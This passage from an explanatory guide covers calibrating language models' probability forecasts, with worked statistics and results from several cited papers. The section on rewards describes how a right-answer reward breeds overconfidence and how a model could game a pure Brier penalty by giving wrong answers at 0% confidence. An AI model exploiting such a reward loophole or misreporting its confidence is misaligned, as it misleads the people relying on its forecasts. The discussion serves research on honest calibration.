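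A single correction for all subjects is risky. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CHAIN* that models' forecasting errors vary by subject and type of question. One cause they describe is repetition in the news. If five articles repeat one official's claim, a model may count them as five pieces of evidence and become too confident. A correction fitted on little-reported events would miss this error. Liu and colleagues try to prevent it by removing heavily overlapping lines of evidence before calculating a probability.

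The formula can also take the question into account. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* trains a small language model to read the question and another model's forecast, then return a corrected probability. The small model learns from outcomes and from how much human forecasters agreed. The paper reports generally better calibration than the traditional formulas, and improvements on questions from Kalshi, a platform not in the training data. This method used 7,824 training questions and needs much more data than Platt scaling, which fits only two numbers.

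### Averaging several forecasts

The same model can give 50%, 70% and 90% on three attempts at one question. If the event happens, the Brier penalties are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The average forecast of 70% has a penalty of 0.09. The difference, 0.027, is the variance of the three forecasts, and it is the same if the event doesn't happen. The average forecast therefore always has a lower penalty than the expected penalty of a forecast picked at random, unless the forecasts are identical.

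Averaging can also create a calibration error. Suppose two analysts start from a base rate of 50%, and each finds one piece of evidence that triples the odds of the event, so each forecasts 75%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they give odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, but the average forecast is still 75%. Platt scaling with a = 2 would correct this. If both analysts found the same evidence, 75% is correct and a should be 1. The right a for an average therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and repeated runs of one model usually share most of their information.

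### AIA Forecaster

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system that combines averaging with an outward push. They work for Bridgewater, an investment firm with an obvious commercial interest in forecasting. The system has three stages:

1. OpenAI's o3 model researches a question ten times. Each run chooses its own news searches and writes a probability.
2. A supervising model reads the ten explanations, identifies disagreements and searches for facts that could settle them. It then proposes a new probability and rates its confidence in the change. The system adopts the new probability if that rating is high, and otherwise uses the average of the ten.
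3. Platt scaling with a = √3, or about 1.73, pushes the result away from 50%.

On 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, a single run had a Brier score of 0.118, and the average of ten runs had 0.114. These scores imply that a run's forecast typically differed from the average by six or seven percentage points. The median did equally well. A model that weighed up the ten forecasts without new searches scored 0.117, worse than the plain average, because it gave outliers too much weight. The supervisor with searches scored 0.1125, and the complete system 0.1076.

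The superforecasters' median scored 0.1110 on the same questions. Pushing the system's forecasts outward therefore moved it from slightly behind the superforecasters to slightly ahead, although chance could explain the final difference (p = 0.15). To make the comparison fairer, Alur and colleagues also applied Platt scaling to the human forecasts. The system stayed ahead even with the value of a that gave the humans their best score.

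They move probabilities away from 50% because they believe that training on human feedback makes models hedge. Their evidence for this is weak. In one example, o3 gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise within a month, and it rose. But o3 had estimated that such indices rise in about 61% of months, and one rise can't show that 60% was too low. In another example, o3 gave a 97% chance that a swimming record would stand until 20 August 2024, after its own arithmetic suggested more than 99% for an ordinary week. But the period included the Paris Olympics, so some extra caution was reasonable.

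Some of the apparent hedging probably comes from combining forecasts, as with the two analysts, or from the particular questions. The best value of *a* was 2.27 for the system, but it was also 1.72 for the superforecasters' median, and nobody had trained the superforecasters to please chatbot users. Pushing this system's probabilities away from 50% may still be right, but that doesn't mean a single forecast from o3 needs the same correction.

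Alur and colleagues also tested how well a correction fitted on one set of questions works on another. The table compares a formula fitted on ForecastBench, leaving out each question in turn, with one fitted on an older question set by Danny Halawi and colleagues. All scores are for ForecastBench, where the uncorrected average scored 0.1140.

| Correction | Fitted on ForecastBench | Fitted on the older questions |
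|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Platt scaling lost about half its gain when the source of the questions changed. Isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls, lost nearly all of its gain, because a flexible curve also fits chance patterns in the old questions. The fixed value of √3, which came from earlier theoretical work, scored 0.1076, almost as good as a value fitted on questions from the right source. This result is encouraging for a fixed value, but only on this benchmark.

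These scores come from a backtest, with the leakage risks described earlier. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date, and removing suspicious forecasts changed the Brier score by less than 0.001. Their automatic checker caught 16 of the 25 leaks in a sample they read by hand, so some leaks will have remained.

A live test in August 2025 avoided the problem, but only 64 of its markets had closed when the researchers scored it. The system had a Brier score of 0.100 and the market prices 0.111. With so few questions, the margin of error is several times larger than that difference. All 64 markets closed within 11 days of the first forecasts, and no superforecasters took part, so the test provides little evidence about longer-range forecasts or whether the system matches experts. On a larger backtest of 1,610 forecasts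 about politics, economics and technology, the market did better, scoring 0.111 to the system's 0.126. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106.

Without search, the live system had a Brier score of 0.361, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Its forecasts must often have been confident and wrong, and moving such forecasts further from 50% makes them worse.

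### Capping extreme forecasts

A cap lowers any probability above an upper limit, such as 98%, to that limit, and raises any probability below a lower limit to that lower limit. It protects against rare blunders, such as when a bot mistakes an open question for a settled one and answers 99.9%.

Capping extreme forecasts can improve the log score much more than the Brier score. Suppose a bot is right only 97% of the time when it forecasts 99.9%. Capping these forecasts at 98% reduces the average log penalty from 0.208 to 0.137, but the Brier score only from 0.030 to 0.029. If the bot had been right 99.9% of the time, the cap would have added only 0.016 to the log penalty. A cap is therefore useful for a bot that occasionally makes gross errors, especially in Metaculus's tournaments, which use logarithmic scores.

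In a survey of bot makers after Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, 86% of the prize winners used averaging and 38% capped their forecasts. Those who capped their forecasts tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.48), but capping may not be the cause, because careful developers may be more likely to add a cap and also do other things well.

A cap does not correct a 90% forecast that should be 70%. It also erases differences among rare events. With a floor of 2%, a coup with a one-in-a-thousand chance gets the same forecast as one with a one-in-fifty chance.

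### Why a reward for right answers breeds overconfidence

Unlike recalibration, training with reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes many answers, and an algorithm makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. For mathematics and programming, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

On a question where "yes" has a 70% chance of being right, a model that answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time is right in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. A model that always answers "yes" is right in 70%. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the probability of writing "yes" towards 100%, and a tester who reads the token probabilities or counts repeated answers will see near-certainty.

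Under this reward, an answer scores the same whether the model writes its confidence as 70% or 99%, so training does not correct inflated figures. Declining to answer scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so even a wild guess is worthwhile.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a reward that also depends on the stated confidence q. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

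c − (q − c)².

The second term is the Brier penalty. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence, q, equals p, its true chance of being right. That maximum is p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the incentive to report confidence honestly doesn't weaken the incentive to answer correctly.

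Both terms are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score of 0 by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, while an answer with an accurate confidence of 70% would average −0.21. Replacing the Brier penalty with a log penalty brings this problem back. An answer with an accurate confidence of 50% would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is still less than the 0 for a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

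The loophole exists only when the model chooses its own answer. A forecasting question fixes the event, so the model can't swap it for an easier one, and a plain Brier or log reward is enough.

### RLCR inside and outside its training tasks

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had to answer from incomplete evidence. Separately, they trained it on mathematics. They then tested each version on other kinds of questions, including trivia and science. The table gives the ECE.

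| Training | HotpotQA | Other tasks, after HotpotQA | Mathematics | Other tasks, after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and roughly halved it on unfamiliar tasks, where rewarding only right answers had increased it. Accuracy on the training tasks barely fell (62.1% against 63.0% on HotpotQA). But the error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large, seven times the error on the training task. CALIBER, described in the previous section, showed a similar loss on unfamiliar questions.

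The prompt also asked the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number. Without that analysis, RLCR's error rose to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere. Adding the same analysis to the model rewarded only for right answers reduced its error, but still left it at 0.34 and 0.39, so the reward accounted for most of the improvement.

None of these tasks involved forecasting. Every question had an answer that a better-informed model could have given with certainty, so good results don't show that a model can judge how uncertain next month's events are.

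### Training on the outcomes of real events

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date, gave a probability for a Polymarket question and received the negative Brier score as its reward. The first experiments used 10,000 Polymarket questions. Later experiments added 100,000 questions that software had written from the news. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass it would already have learned the outcomes.

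Their first algorithm, GRPO, made the model very overconfident despite the Brier reward. GRPO compares several answers to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division removes the incentive to report honest probabilities.

Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model writes one forecast of 90% and one of 100%. The 100% forecast scores 0.01 higher if the event happens and 0.19 lower if it doesn't, so the 90% forecast scores higher on average, by 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01. But with only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation turns every difference into +1 for the higher-scoring forecast and −1 for the other. The 100% forecast now gets +1 nine times out of ten and −1 once, an average of +0.8. The model learns to exaggerate because a rare large penalty now counts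 no more than a frequent small gain.

With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the share was 7.9%. Dropping the division caused some garbled text and switching between languages, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for both.

The final test used 1,265 Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had settled. The first trained version below, ReMax, used a different algorithm that also avoids the division. It combined seven forecasts per question.

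| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 14-billion-parameter model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training made a small model better calibrated and slightly more accurate than o1, a much larger model. Polymarket's prices were still much more accurate than both. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.03 on a test of this size, so part of each remaining calibration error is noise. The test covers one kind of shift, since its questions are later than the training questions, but both sets come from the same platform and have the same form.

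### Five scoring rules as rewards

In the August 2026 comparison mentioned in the scoring section, Turtel and colleagues trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B on the same 7,076 questions, varying only the scoring rule used as the reward. They also left out the division that had caused the exaggeration in 2025.

| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
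| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Under all five rules, a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability, but the rules differ in how much they penalise errors on each part of the scale. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, where most of the correct probabilities lay in a set with a base rate of 28.5%. Beta(8,8) concentrates on the middle, with more than a thousand times as much weight at 50% as at 10%, so a model gains almost nothing by learning to tell a 10% event from a 3% one. That probably explains why ECE fell only to 0.095 with Beta(8,8).

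The gap between the log and Brier rewards is less certain. When the researchers repeated the training three times with each reward, ECE ranged from 0.031 to 0.063 with the log reward and from 0.059 to 0.073 with the Brier reward. The log reward also had a slightly better average Brier score this time, but the average AUROCs were identical, so either reward is a reasonable choice.

According to a statistical model that the researchers fitted to the forecasts, about 60% of the improvement from training with the log reward came from removing a general bias in the probabilities, and about a quarter came from reducing random variation. Better information about which events would happen accounted for only 13%, compared with 37% for the Brier reward. Platt scaling can also remove a general bias, and averaging can reduce random variation. Turtel and colleagues didn't test Platt scaling on the untrained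 model, so we don't know how much of the gain in calibration its two fitted numbers would have provided.

Taking the median of five forecasts improved the untrained model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179 but left its ECE almost unchanged, at 0.107, as one would expect if the runs share the same bias.

The 965 test questions give little information about distribution shift. The same software generated the training and test questions from news in the same period, and the two sets have nearly equal base rates (28.5% and 27.0%). The paper doesn't state that the test questions are later than the training questions. If the split was random, both sets could contain questions about the same negotiation or court case with different deadlines, and the model could have learned something about the outcome in training. The results show that the choice of reward matters on questions like those in training,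 but not that an ECE of 0.043 would hold for questions written by people or about later events.

That software belongs to Lightning Rod Labs, which sells forecasting technology and employs three authors of this study and three of the 2025 one. The company's commercial interest is a good reason to want an independent test on questions it didn't write. Still, both papers report unfavorable results, including failed training runs and the market's lead.

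### Matching the correction to the fault

A calibration curve shows most of what a tester needs to choose a correction.

| Fault | Correction | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities too close to 0 and 1 | Platt scaling with a below 1 | Weak discrimination |
| Probabilities too close to the middle | Platt scaling with a above 1 | Forecasts on the wrong side of 50%, which get worse |
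| Probabilities too high, or too low, across the scale | Platt scaling with b | Later changes in the base rate |
| Different forecasts on each attempt | Averaging | Errors that all attempts share |
| Occasional blunders near 0 or 1 | A cap, and a search for the bug | Errors in the middle of the scale |
| Opposite errors in different subjects | A separate correction for each subject, given enough questions | Subjects with no record |
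| Number stands for confidence in the answer | A clearer prompt | Any real miscalibration underneath |
| AUROC near 0.5 | Better evidence, or training on outcomes | – |

The corrections interact, so their order matters. Averaging forecasts changes the best value of a in Platt scaling, so a tester should fit the scaling to averaged forecasts if the system will use them. A cap on extreme probabilities should come last, because a later correction that moves probabilities away from 50% could push them past the cap.

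### Monitoring a correction

A correction should be tested on later questions than any used to fit it. A random split puts related questions in both the fitting and test sets and hides changes over time. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* is a good example of a split by date. The researchers trained on questions that settled before April 2025, used those from April to July to choose settings, and tested on 1,614 that settled between August 2025 and January 2026.

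The tester should score the raw forecasts, the corrected forecasts and the base rate on the later questions. If the corrected forecasts don't score better than the raw ones, it is better to leave the model's probabilities uncorrected. With only a hundred or so settled questions, the fitted a is so uncertain that a value partway between it and 1 is safer.

Once the correction is in use, the tester can check it by fitting Platt scaling again to the corrected forecasts and their outcomes. If the correction still works, *a* should be near 1 and *b* near 0. With 400 forecasts like those in the invented example, the margin on *a* is about 0.26 either way, so 0.9 is within the margin, but 0.6 means that the corrected forecasts are still overconfident.

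After some changes, the tester should refit the correction without waiting for such a warning. A new model version may give probabilities too close to 50% where the old one gave probabilities that were too extreme, and the old a would then move them in the wrong direction. A new prompt, search tool or source of questions can have the same effect, as can access to market prices. The tester should store the raw probability as well as the corrected one, because the next correction has to be fitted to raw probabilities. Until enough questions from the new set-up have settled, the old correction is only a guess, because its record on the old questions doesn't apply.
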